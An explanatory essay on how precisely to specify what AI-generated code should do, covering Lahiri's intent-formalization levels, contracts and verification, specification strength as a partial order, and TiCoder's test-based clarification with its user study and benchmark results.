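# How precisely to specify what AI-generated code should do

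## Requests, specifications and checks

A large language model is a program that is trained on a large amount of text and produces new text in response to a request. Source code is also text, so these models can write programs. A user describes a program in English, and the model returns Python or Java code that usually runs. Software engineers have long asked how precisely to state what a program must do. The question matters more now because someone who did not write a program, and may never read it, can judge it only against what they asked for.

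Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, recounts in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the first code-writing models, such as OpenAI's Codex of 2021, worked as autocomplete. They suggested a line or a short block, and the developer accepted or rejected each suggestion. Coding agents such as Claude Code are language models running in a loop with tools. An agent plans a change, edits files across a project, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, often without a person stepping in before the end. The developer now supervises the work instead of writing the code. In what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding", the developer is closer to a consumer, describing what they want and taking the code with little or no review.

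### Why people accept code they have not read

The usual safeguard against bad code is review. Before a change enters a shared codebase, its author opens a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reads and approves. Agents produce these proposals faster than colleagues can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company whose management told developers to double their output with AI. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. When people did review AI-written changes, they seem, if anything, to have reviewed them more closely, since those changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge.

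*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less dramatic figures than that one firm's, drawn from the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The rate fell below 30% only among developers who run fleets of agents, and that group had reviewed only about half of its pull requests in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. Much of the difference may therefore come from who uses agents heavily. A few firms have deliberately stopped human review. The software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans", quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code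 Review Practices* (2026).

People can accept generated code without reviewing it even if they don't much trust the models. ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reported that 84% of developers in Stack Overflow's yearly survey used AI tools or planned to, but nearly half did not trust the tools' accuracy. The volume of code is a bigger reason than trust for skipping review. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that an agent makes "a thousand lines of changes in one operation, I'm not reading it". The code is also often good enough. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that project maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, and 54.9% of those were merged without further changes. Some users also cannot review the code because they do not program.

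### The intent gap

Lahiri's main example is a request of a few words: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. Here are two programs that do it.

```
def keep_one(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def keep_unique(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

Given [1,2,3,2,4], the first returns [1,2,3,4], keeping one copy of each number. The second returns [1,3,4], removing 2 entirely because it occurs twice. Lahiri presents the first as the typical answer from a language model. It would suit someone tidying a mailing list, but someone searching for serial numbers that nobody has reused would need the second, and the first would give them a plausible but wrong answer.

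Both programs run, and they return the same result on any list without repeats, so a quick trial on [5,8,2] would not distinguish them. Neither has a bug in the ordinary sense, and whether either is wrong depends on what the user meant. A *misreading* is an interpretation that fits the words of a request but not what the user meant. The *intent gap* is the difference between what a user means and what the generated program does. It can come from a misreading or from a fault in a program written to the right interpretation, such as a crash on an empty list.

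Human teams have always had this problem. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) describes an imaginary team of four, three sprints into building "notification preferences". The product manager means a switch for each channel, the backend engineer has built a single on/off switch, the frontend developer expects to hook into the phone's own settings, and the designer has drawn something that would require rebuilding half of the user service. Lahiri argues that AI makes the problem worse because it produces more code per hour of human attention and because that code looks right. A model trained on working programs writes fluent code whether or not it does what the user wanted. He also claims that AI-written bugs are harder to spot than hand-written ones. He offers no measurement, but the two functions above make the claim easy to believe.

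A better model would partly close the gap. It would make fewer plain errors, and it may guess the common interpretation more often or stop to ask. But the words "remove duplicates" do not specify which interpretation is intended, so somebody has to supply that information in some form, however well the model writes Python. To that extent, Lahiri is right that better code generation is not the whole remedy.

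### Specifications, and three ways to check them

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes the difficulty in terms of sets. Let U be the set of all programs the user would accept, so that a program p is correct if and only if p ∈ U. Nobody has written U down, and an English description has no formal meaning that a computer could use to decide whether p is in U. A *specification* s, a statement of what the program should do in a form that can be checked, stands in for U. The programs that satisfy s form the set ⟦s⟧, and a computer can at least begin to check whether p is in that set.

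For the user who wanted [1,3,4], Lahiri writes a specification that amounts to this:

```
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)  # nothing extra
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)  # nothing missing
```

The first line requires every element of the result to occur exactly once in the input. The second requires every element that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. `keep_one` fails the first line on [1,2,3,2,4] because its result contains 2, while `keep_unique` passes both.

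However, the two lines also accept [4,3,1], which is in the wrong order, and [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate. A program could therefore return duplicates and still satisfy a specification for removing them. In set terms, ⟦s⟧ contains programs that are not in U. Researchers would score this as a shortfall in *completeness* (rejecting incorrect behaviour) rather than in *soundness* (not rejecting correct behaviour). In a worse case, the specification is *vacuous*, meaning it constrains the program so little that a wrong program satisfies it. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives a sample test for a sorting function. The test checks only that each number in the output is no larger than the next, so a function that returns an empty list for every input passes.

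Lahiri's two lines form a *postcondition*, a condition that must hold of a function's result for every permitted input. Two related terms are easiest to see in a small function that finds the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
    assert len(numbers) > 0           # precondition
    best = numbers[0]
    i = 1
    while i < len(numbers):
        # invariant: best is the largest of the first i numbers
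        if numbers[i] > best:
            best = numbers[i]
        i = i + 1
    assert best in numbers            # postcondition, first half
    assert all(x <= best for x in numbers)  # second half
    return best
```

A *precondition* must hold before anyone calls the function; here, the list must not be empty. An *invariant* stays true throughout a loop, as in this case, or throughout the life of a data structure. For example, a bank account may have the invariant that its balance never goes below zero. The preconditions, postconditions and invariants of a piece of code form its *contract*.

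A contract describes what should hold. Checking whether it does is a separate task, and Lahiri distinguishes three ways to do it. Suppose a model had written `best = 0` instead of `best = numbers[0]` and started the loop at the first number. This mistake would show only when every number in the list is negative.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs. A *test* pairs one input with the output or behaviour expected for it, such as [3,9,4] and 9. The faulty function passes this test and every other test in which some number is positive. It wrongly returns 0 for [-5,-2], but testing reveals this only if somebody thinks to try a list of negative numbers. Tests take little effort and work in any language, but they cover finitely many inputs, so the program may still fail on an input nobody tested.

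The second way is to leave the conditions in the program and evaluate them each time it runs. If the function receives a list of negative numbers, it stops with an error instead of returning 0, even if nobody foresaw that case. But the conditions take time to evaluate (the postcondition above scans the whole list again), and they detect a fault only when an input triggers it, possibly while a customer is using the program.

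A proof covers all permitted inputs without running the program on any of them. For the correct version of `largest`, the proof has three steps. First, before the loop starts, `best` is the first number in the list, so it is the largest of the first i numbers when i is 1. The precondition rules out an empty list, which would have no first number. Second, if `best` is the largest of the first i numbers, then after one pass through the loop it is the largest of the first i+1. Third, the loop stops when i equals the length of the list, so `best` is then the largest number in the list, as the postcondition requires. The first step fails for the faulty version, because nothing shows that its starting value, 0, is in the list.

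A *verifier* is a program that checks such a proof or searches for one. Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, for most of the search. Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, which check each step of a proof that a person or a model supplies. *Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification on all permitted inputs, under stated assumptions such as that the compiler works correctly. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches what the user wanted. A verifier could prove that `keep_one` returns exactly one copy of each number, but this would not help someone looking for serial numbers that had not been reused.

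### Lahiri's four levels

Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for translating informal intent into checkable specifications, and he sorts the specifications into four levels. The table shows each level for the second reading of "remove duplicates". The first two entries are Lahiri's.

| Level | Example | How a computer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])` should return `[1,3,4]` | runs the program on this input |
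| Code contracts | `assert all(nums.count(x) == 1 for x in res)` | evaluates the condition whenever the program runs |
| Logical contracts | for every x, x is in the result if and only if x occurs exactly once in the input | tries to prove it for all permitted inputs |
| Domain-specific languages | `SELECT n FROM list GROUP BY n HAVING COUNT(*) = 1` | generates the program from it |

A *domain-specific language* is a notation made for one kind of problem. A familiar example is SQL, the query language of databases. It distinguishes the two readings of the request, since the other reading would be written `SELECT DISTINCT n`. Lahiri reserves his fourth level for languages whose specifications a tool turns into provably correct code. SQL doesn't meet that standard, because ordinary database engines come with no such proof. His example is 3D, a language for describing the layout of binary messages.

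Anyone who writes Python or Java can use the first two levels. Logical contracts need a language built for verification, and they may include things an ordinary program cannot execute, such as statements about infinitely many values or "ghost" variables used only in the proof. Lahiri stresses that the levels help one another, since tests can expose a bad postcondition, postconditions help in finding invariants, and invariants support proofs. A team can also stop at an early level. TiCoder, which he worked on, asks the user to approve or reject a few tests on which candidate programs produce different results.

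The ordering is slightly oversimplified. A code contract and a logical contract can state the same condition and differ only in how a computer checks it. A specification at the third level can also be incomplete, because a verifier can prove a weak condition too. A *complete functional specification* must accept, for every permitted input, all the results the user would accept and no others.

The framework rests on Lahiri's claim that a shortage of specifications, not of code, limits how reliable software can be. Lahiri argues that models now produce code in abundance and that test runners, solvers and proof assistants have matured over decades, yet "verification tools remain idle" because they have nothing to verify the code against. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since checking code requires a specification. But the article is a call for research funding by someone who builds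 verification tools, and it does not count how many projects lack specifications or how many failures better ones would have prevented.

Specifications are scarce partly because, as *The Specification Spectrum* observes, a formal specification for a messy real-world application is often harder and longer to write than the application itself. Lahiri answers that language models can draft specifications as well as code. Even if they can, someone must confirm that the draft matches what the user meant. Only the user can do that, so the main shortage may turn out to be of the user's attention. Elsewhere in the same article, Lahiri concedes that the central bottleneck is validating specifications, rather than their absence.

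He goes too far when he writes that formal specifications become the only scalable way to check generated code once people stop reading it. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* had AI review the code, which also scales. But an AI reviewer has only the same ambiguous request to go on, so there is little reason to expect it to notice that the user wanted [1,3,4].

### Specification files in plain English

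In one sense, specifications are plentiful. Agarwal and colleagues collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories, and developers added 92% of those files in 2026. Nearly all are prose. They come from *spec-driven development*, in which a developer and an agent write down what the software should do before the agent writes any code.

GitHub's Spec Kit, released in September 2025, is one of the most widely used tools for specifying AI-generated code. The developer first records the project's fixed principles in a file named `constitution.md`. They then describe a feature, and the agent expands the description into `spec.md`, with user stories, acceptance criteria and edge cases. The agent then drafts a technical plan, breaks it into tasks and carries them out. The files are in Markdown, which is plain text with light formatting. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with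 AI* (2025) explains that this process is needed because a prompt like "add photo sharing to my app" leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements.

This way of organising work has advantages. A specification file stays in the project after the chat session ends, so colleagues and later agents can read it. Writing it can also make the request more precise. One practitioner interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues goes through the agent's draft asking "is that what I want?", which is the question that the person with the serial numbers needed to ask. Most of those interviewed found that agents worked more reliably from a specification, although they could not tell this effect apart from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit compared the approach with direct prompting and reported that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long,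 with no proof of better code.

These files have no fixed meaning. A computer can check a result against Lahiri's postcondition and will return the same answer, true or false, every time. Before it can check a result against the sentence "the function removes duplicates from the list", something has to interpret the sentence. GitHub calls its specifications "executable", meaning that a model turns them into code, but misreadings arise in that step.

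Spec Kit has commands that sound like checks, and the agent carries them out. One compares the codebase with the specification and the plan, adds any missing work to the task list, and repeats until it reports that the code has converged with them. Another produces checklists that the project likens to "unit tests for English". According to the command's instructions, in the copy at skills.sh's *speckit-checklist*, these checklists judge how well the requirements are written and expressly not whether the code meets them. GitHub's *Spec Kit* page lists "heavy reliance" on models' ability to interpret specifications as part of the project's philosophy.

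So Lahiri's label for such files, "informal and uncheckable", is slightly too harsh, because an agent can compare prose with code and will often catch an omission. It cannot settle an ambiguity this way. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, an agent may find the code consistent with an ambiguous requirement because the requirement allows several implementations. For example, `keep_one` and `keep_unique` both remove duplicates. Even when the wording is clear, an agent may not follow it. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried three of these tools and often saw agents disregard what the files contained. In one case, an agent mistook Spec Kit's research notes on existing classes for a new specification and wrote the classes again. With another tool, she generated code several times from the same specification and got different code. She also recalls that older, machine-readable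 specification languages offered software that helped authors keep a specification valid and consistent.

Some sentences in a prose specification could be turned into checks fairly easily. Spec Kit's sample request describes a photo organiser in which albums are never inside other albums. This is an invariant written in English, and a program could enforce it by preventing any album from having a parent. The request also includes a "tile-like interface" for photos, which is much harder to turn into a condition a computer can check. Prose files can hold both kinds of sentence, which is part of their appeal.

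In practice, tests do the mechanical checking, and the agent usually writes them too. Nearly all of the practitioners interviewed relied on agent-written tests, and only some also read the code. If an agent wrongly takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, it can put that reading into the specification, the program and the tests, and every test will pass. A person who read the specification carefully could still catch the mistake. But most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read their specifications only in part, or had another agent review them.

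## What makes one specification more precise than another

Lahiri's four levels run from tests to domain-specific languages. Whether specifications at each level are more precise than those at the level before depends on what "more precise" means. Researchers who study how to derive programs from specifications have defined one meaning exactly.

### Specifications as sets

A specification of a function can be expressed as a set of pairs, each made up of a possible input and an acceptable outcome for it. For `largest`, the pair ([3,9,4], 9) is acceptable and ([3,9,4], 4) is not. Mili, Desharnais and Gagné, in *Formal models of stepwise refinements of programs*, describe this as one of the three most common ways to express a specification.

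A program is also a set of pairs, each made up of an input and the outcome the program produces for it. The program satisfies a specification if the specification allows every one of those pairs. A University of Washington lecture defines satisfaction this way and adds that "P is correct" is meaningless by itself because it doesn't name a specification.

One specification is *stronger* than another if its set of acceptable pairs lies inside the other's and is smaller. Computer scientists also say it *refines* the other. Any program that satisfies the stronger specification also satisfies the weaker one. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a course text, concludes that a developer can replace a specification with a stronger one without breaking the code that calls the function.

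Relaxing a precondition makes a specification stronger. If a precondition excludes an input, the function may do anything with that input, including crash, so every input-output pair containing it is acceptable. Relaxing the precondition rules out some of those pairs. MIT's example is a function that finds the position of a value in a list. One version of the specification requires the value to occur exactly once, and another requires it to occur at least once. A program that crashes on repeated values satisfies the first version but not the second, so the second is stronger.

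The strongest possible specification is useless because no program can satisfy it. Meyer (2015), in *Theory of Programs*, describes it as accepting every input, allowing no result, and refining every other specification. At the opposite extreme is one he calls Havoc, which accepts every input and allows any result. A developer can accidentally write a specification that no program can satisfy. For example, if a rule requires ascending order and a mistaken test expects [2,1] for the input [1,2], no result is acceptable for that input.

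These definitions fit functions better than they fit continuously running software. Meyer wrote in 2015 that they covered such software too, since it just repeats individual steps. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) restricts them to programs that turn an input into an output, and leaves operating systems and similar software to a future extension.

### Sorting a list

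A specification for sorting integers takes two lines of Python, after importing `Counter`, which counts how often each element occurs:

```
assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))  # ordered
assert Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)  # same elements, equally often
```

For the input [3,1,3], the first line accepts [1,3,3], but it also accepts [7], [1,3] and the empty list. Requiring the same elements without counting them would still allow [1,3]. Together, the two lines allow only [1,3,3], because the counts determine which numbers appear and how often, the order determines where they go, and swapping the two 3s gives the same list.

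This changes when the elements are records. Suppose a shop sorts its orders by day, and Ann and Bob both ordered on Monday. The result may list either order first, because both lists are sorted by day and contain the same records. If m different orders share a day, there are m! ways to arrange them, so ten orders on one Monday allow 3,628,800 results. A third condition, that records with equal keys keep their original order, refines the specification further and brings the number of results back to one. Programmers call a sort with this property *stable*.

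The clause about equal counts excludes most of the wrong answers, but it is awkward to prove. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports that models do much worse at Rocq proofs when a specification uses Permutation, the library's name for this condition. Rocq can often prove simple arithmetic automatically, but for permutations the model has to choose the right lemma from the library. It frequently tries to prove everything from the definitions instead and gets stuck.

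### Specifications that cannot be ranked

The sorting conditions can be ranked by strength, but many pairs of specifications can't, so mathematicians call the ordering *partial*. Suppose a developer writes three tests that expect the correct sorted list for the inputs [3,1,2], [2,2] and [5]. A function that returns the right answer for those inputs and [9,1] for everything else passes the tests but violates the rule that the output is ordered. A function that always returns the empty list obeys the rule but fails all three tests. The tests determine the answer on three inputs and allow anything elsewhere, while the rule excludes unordered outputs on every input. Neither specification is stronger, because neither one's set of allowed input-output pairs contains the other's.

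The developer can require both, which makes a stronger specification than either alone. But a function that passes the three tests and returns the empty list for every other input would still satisfy it.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Path2Spec* when they compared generated contracts with human-written ones. They used SpecGen, a tool that prompts a model to write contracts for Java code, on a benchmark of 125 programs. Of the 107 generated pairs of preconditions and postconditions that passed a verifier, 37 were weaker than the human version. Another 29 could not be ranked against it, for instance because they accepted more inputs but guaranteed less about the result. The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so the proportions are weak evidence about current models. Precision remains a partial order whichever model is used, so some pairs of specifications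 cannot be ranked.

### Strength, coverage and the check

People who call a specification precise may be referring to its *strength*, as defined above, its *coverage* (how much of the system it describes), or how thoroughly someone has checked the program against it. Each of these can vary independently of the others.

A specification's coverage can be narrow even for a single function. MIT's course text has a function that adds up the absolute values of the numbers in a list. It returns the right total, but it also overwrites the caller's list, turning [-5,-3,-2] into [5,3,2]. If the caller then adds up the list, the answer is 10 instead of -10. A postcondition that covers only the returned total would not rule this out, however exact it was.

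*Lightweight formal methods* (Jackson and Wing, 1996) argues that formalizing everything about a large system is infeasible, so the question is "which details merit the cost of formalization". Jackson's *Micromodels of Software* proposes very small models of the tricky aspects of a design, and contrasts them with type checking, which requires the same degree of attention for every part. A type checker might establish that every sorting function in a program returns a list of integers. A micromodel might describe one difficult part in detail and omit the rest.

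Strictly speaking, coverage is a kind of strength, because a specification of a whole system that omits one component allows that component to do anything. The distinction is still useful because people usually judge strength by the part they are reading.

A thorough check is easy to mistake for a strong specification. A proof that a program never crashes, such as Anthropic's crash-freedom proofs, is a strong check of a weak specification, because it rules out only crashes. A "sorting" function that returns its input unchanged would pass.

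A verifier can accept a specification that barely constrains what the code does. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 verified specifications of Java methods, most of them written by language models, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. A verifier will also accept the vacuous postcondition "true". About a third of the specifications from two prompting methods lacked a postcondition, compared with 2.6% from another. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. These figures cover models as old as CodeLlama as well as newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

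Misu and colleagues give the example of a method that swaps a letter between upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. The generated postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital, so "a" could become "Q". The precondition excludes "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The verifier still accepts the method with this specification. A repair would tighten the postcondition and loosen the precondition, and both changes would strengthen the specification.

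A few tests can catch specification errors that such a proof misses. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several versions of a postcondition. The program verified against every version, but the tests exposed the wrong ones.

The table applies these distinctions to five examples. The last is a message format written in 3D, the language behind Lahiri's fourth level.

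| Specification and check | What it excludes | What it covers | Inputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sorting tests | every wrong result on three inputs | one function | three |
| Both sorting conditions, evaluated as the program runs | every wrong result, for integers | one function | those that occur |
| Both sorting conditions, proved | every wrong result, for integers | one function | all |
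| Proof that a server never crashes | crashes | the whole server | all permitted |
| Message format in 3D, with a generated parser | wrong parsing | reading messages | all |

### Where domain-specific languages belong

The specifications in the table can't be ranked on a single line, because they differ in several ways that can vary separately. Moving from runtime checks to a proof changes only the last column. The crash-freedom proof is stronger than the three tests on coverage and checking, but it allows wrong answers that the tests would catch. Lahiri, by contrast, places his levels on one line from partial to complete, and *The Specification Spectrum* uses a similar line that runs from tests through general properties and types to proofs.

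The dispute is clearest for domain-specific languages. Lahiri puts them at the far end because they are complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from them. This is fair for 3D, where a format description determines which sequences of bytes are valid messages. The generated parser comes with a proof that it follows the description, so the developer has no separate program to compare with the specification.

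These languages could equally go in the middle, because each covers one aspect of a system. 3D cannot describe what a server must do with a message after reading it, nor can it express the sorting conditions. Lahiri also describes his levels as increasing in expressiveness, but the last step reduces it, since Dafny can express far more than 3D. A restricted language can still be worth having. Jackson and Wing argue that generality in a specification language makes analysis harder, so a tool may be able to check more when the notation is restricted.

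A specification can also be incomplete even if a tool can generate code from it. Meyer and Weber point out that some languages accept a condition such as "the output squared equals the input" and let the compiler derive a square-root algorithm. For the input 9, that condition allows both 3 and -3, so the compiler chooses between them. Similarly, the SQL query for removing duplicates doesn't specify an order, so the database chooses one and could return 4, 1 and 3 to someone who wanted [1,3,4].

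Lahiri's placement is therefore right within the area a language was made for, but misleading about the system as a whole. A team might take the line as advice to keep moving along it. But if the team already has a verified parser, it may gain more from ten tests of its refund code than from a second verified parser.

### Leaving things open, and saying too much

A stronger specification is better only up to a point. Let A be the set of pairs the user would accept. A specification is complete if it allows only pairs in A, and sound if it allows every pair in A. Strengthening a specification can therefore improve completeness but can only harm soundness. A complete functional specification allows exactly the pairs in A, so if the shop doesn't care whether Ann or Bob comes first, the specification must allow both orders.

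MIT's course text calls specifications that allow several results *underdetermined*. A program that meets such a specification can still behave predictably. It may put Ann first every time, but its callers have no right to rely on that, and the developer may later switch to a faster method that puts Bob first.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* considers a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. The request leaves open whether to multiply by 1.6 or 1.609, along with most of the design. The essay calls a specification sufficient if the user would be satisfied with any reasonable program that meets it. The word "reasonable" excludes programs such as a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. By this standard, a user who likes the first program they receive hasn't shown that their request was sufficient, because another attempt might have produced one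 they disliked.

Specifying too much causes two problems. Suppose a test of the shop's sorting function requires Ann before Bob. The test rejects a correct program that lists Bob first. It also blocks the switch to the faster method unless somebody realizes the test is too strict and changes it.

Existing code is full of such accidental requirements. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) starts from a specification that asks only for x to become x + y. One program meets it by repeatedly adding 1 to x and subtracting 1 from y until y reaches zero. The simpler instruction `x = x + y` also meets it, but leaves y unchanged. Someone who treats the loop as the specification must reject the simpler program or add a pointless instruction that sets y to zero. Nothing in the loop shows that only the new value of x was required. An agent has the same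 difficulty when it is asked to rewrite old code "with the same behaviour" or when it writes tests by recording what the current program returns.

Wording can also have this effect. MIT advises against describing a search as going down the list until it finds the value, because this suggests that the function must return the first match even if any match would do. It recommends stating what must be true of the result, not the steps. Models do not always do this. In an example from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition closer to the implementation than the expert's.

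## Tests that settle likely misreadings

A single test can show which reading of a request a program follows if the readings give different results on the test's input, as the readings of "remove duplicates" do on [1,2,3,2,4]. Such inputs are hard to find without knowing in advance how the model may have misread the request. TiCoder has a model answer the same request many times and looks for inputs on which the answers differ.

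### How TiCoder chooses its questions

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried it on people and on benchmarks. The user describes a single function in English. TiCoder then goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes many candidate programs for the request and, separately, many tests. Nobody has checked the tests yet, and some expect wrong results.
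2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
3. It picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly and shows it to the user as a question: should this input give this result?
4. The user answers yes, no or undefined. "Undefined" means that the function need not handle the input, as with the square root of -4.
5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the candidates that return anything else. After a no, it discards those that return the result shown. After "undefined" it discards none.
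6. It returns to step 3 with the remaining candidates, and stops after a set number of questions or when it has no tests left.

The user receives the approved tests and a list of the surviving programs, ranked by how many generated tests they pass. In a second version of TiCoder, a user who rejects a test also types the correct result, so TiCoder can discard every program that returns something different.

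In step 3, a test that P candidates pass and F candidates fail gets a score of min(P,F) / max(P,F). The score is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the candidates agree. An even split is best because either answer removes half of the candidates.

### Ten candidates for "remove duplicates"

Suppose a model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates". Five keep the first copy of each number in the original order, two return one copy of each number in ascending order, and three delete every number that occurs more than once.

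| Candidates | Result for [3,1,3,2] | Result for [1,2,3,2,4] |
|---|---|---|
| Five that keep first copies | [3,1,2] | [1,2,3,4] |
| Two that sort | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,4] |
| Three that delete repeated values | [1,2] | [1,3,4] |

TiCoder could ask whether [3,1,3,2] should give [3,1,2], a test that five candidates pass and five fail. It could instead ask whether [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,2,3,4], which seven pass and three fail. Dividing the smaller group by the larger gives scores of 1 and 3/7 (about 0.43), so TiCoder asks about [3,1,3,2].

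Information theory ranks the two questions in the same order. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share p of the candidates passes a test, and the user is equally likely to want any of the ten, the answer carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For the even split this is 1 bit. For the split of seven to three it is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or about 0.88 bits. The difference seems small, but it shows up in the number of questions. If TiCoder starts with [3,1,3,2], a yes leaves only the five programs that keep first copies. A no leaves the other five, and the second question separates them. That takes 1.5 questions on average. Starting with [1,2,3,2,4] takes 1.7. If the user types the result, [3,1,3,2] needs only one question, because each group returns something different. *Active Task Disambiguation with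 LLMs* (2025) applies the same principle to clarifying questions in general, choosing the one with the largest estimated gain in information.

The calculation assumes that the user is equally likely to want any of the candidates. But ten samples from a model show how the model tends to interpret a request, which may not be what this user means. If nine candidates kept first copies and one deleted every value that was repeated, the question that separates them would score only 1/9, or 0.47 bits. TiCoder would rank it behind any test that split the candidates more evenly, even one about a detail the user doesn't care about. Yet a user looking for serial numbers that nobody has reused needs to be asked that question. Lahiri lists ranking questions by the bugs they would prevent as an open problem, with TiCoder only a first step towards solving it.

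Crashes can also make the score misleading, because it ignores candidates that crash on a test. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a function that crashes on an empty list because it divides by the list's length. Of 80 distinct candidates, 8 passed a test with an empty list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The test scored 8/11, the highest of any test. Since the correct program also crashes on that input, the right answer was "undefined", and asking about the test removed no candidates.

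### The user study

Fakhoury and colleagues asked 15 programmers to judge AI-written code. Each did three short tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of beginner Python problems, using a different assistant for each task. For every task they saw up to five programs, one correct and four with faults that GPT-3.5 had introduced, and had to say which, if any, was right. The first assistant listed the five programs. The second began by asking whether two tests should pass, and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed only the inputs of those tests and had the participant type the results.

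| | Programs listed | Yes or no to two tests | Results typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Cognitive load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. With both kinds of question, participants also reported a statistically significant fall in cognitive load, meaning how demanding they found the task.

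Lahiri describes the participants as 15 professional developers, but six worked in industry and nine in academia. A bigger limitation is that the conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that each caught one or two of the faulty programs, and the correct program was always among the five. Participants worked from a set description, which the researchers explained on request. So the study shows that two good tests help people recognise code that fits a purpose they already understand. It gives less evidence that the tests would reveal something a user had in mind but failed to mention.

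### The benchmark experiment

To try TiCoder on more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a program that answered TiCoder's questions using the benchmark's own solution, so the answers were always correct. For each of 427 problems from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, a similar benchmark, each model wrote 100 candidate programs and 50 tests. The table gives the share of MBPP problems on which the top-ranked program passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The last column gives the share on which at least one of the 100 candidates passed.

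| Model | No questions | One yes/no question | Five yes/no questions | Five questions, results typed | Any of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9% | 28.6% | 53.7% | 66.6% | 69.6% |
| code-davinci-002 | 48.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% | 87.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.9% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4-32k | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 85.8% | 87.4% |

For the two GPT models, most of the gain came from the first question. The last column shows the highest score possible, because TiCoder can only choose among programs the model has already written. With typed results, TiCoder came within about three percentage points of that limit for all four models.

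The article's headline average gain of about 46 percentage points does not match its results. Across all seven models and both benchmarks, the average gain after five typed answers works out to about 33.5 points. The gain was 35 to 54 points for the older models and 16 to 22 for the three chat models, which were the best at the time. All seven models date from 2022 and 2023. Since the better models gained less, a current model would probably gain even less on problems this short and clearly worded.

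### Do current coding agents gain from asking?

A better model can't recover a requirement that the user left out, and running the code again doesn't help. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model retries using test results, ambiguity in the task description leaves an error that this feedback cannot remove.

Recent experiments support this. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that every model it tested did much worse on ambiguous programming problems than on complete ones, and that clarification before coding recovered part of the loss. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks. One was "remove duplicates", with the same two readings that Lahiri uses. Models often wrote incompatible programs for the same wording, which is the disagreement TiCoder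 needs. When asked whether a request was ambiguous, they too often flagged clear requests and usually could not locate the ambiguity. That favours comparing what the programs do, as TiCoder does, over asking a model to inspect the wording.

Coding agents generally ask their questions in English and about much larger tasks. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o cut much of the detail from 500 real bug reports. Agents worked from the full report, the shortened report alone, or the shortened report with the chance to question a model that had the full one. When required to ask questions, all the agents fixed significantly more bugs, up to 74% more than without questions. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with the full report. Some of the help was about which file to edit, which an agent could have found out for itself.

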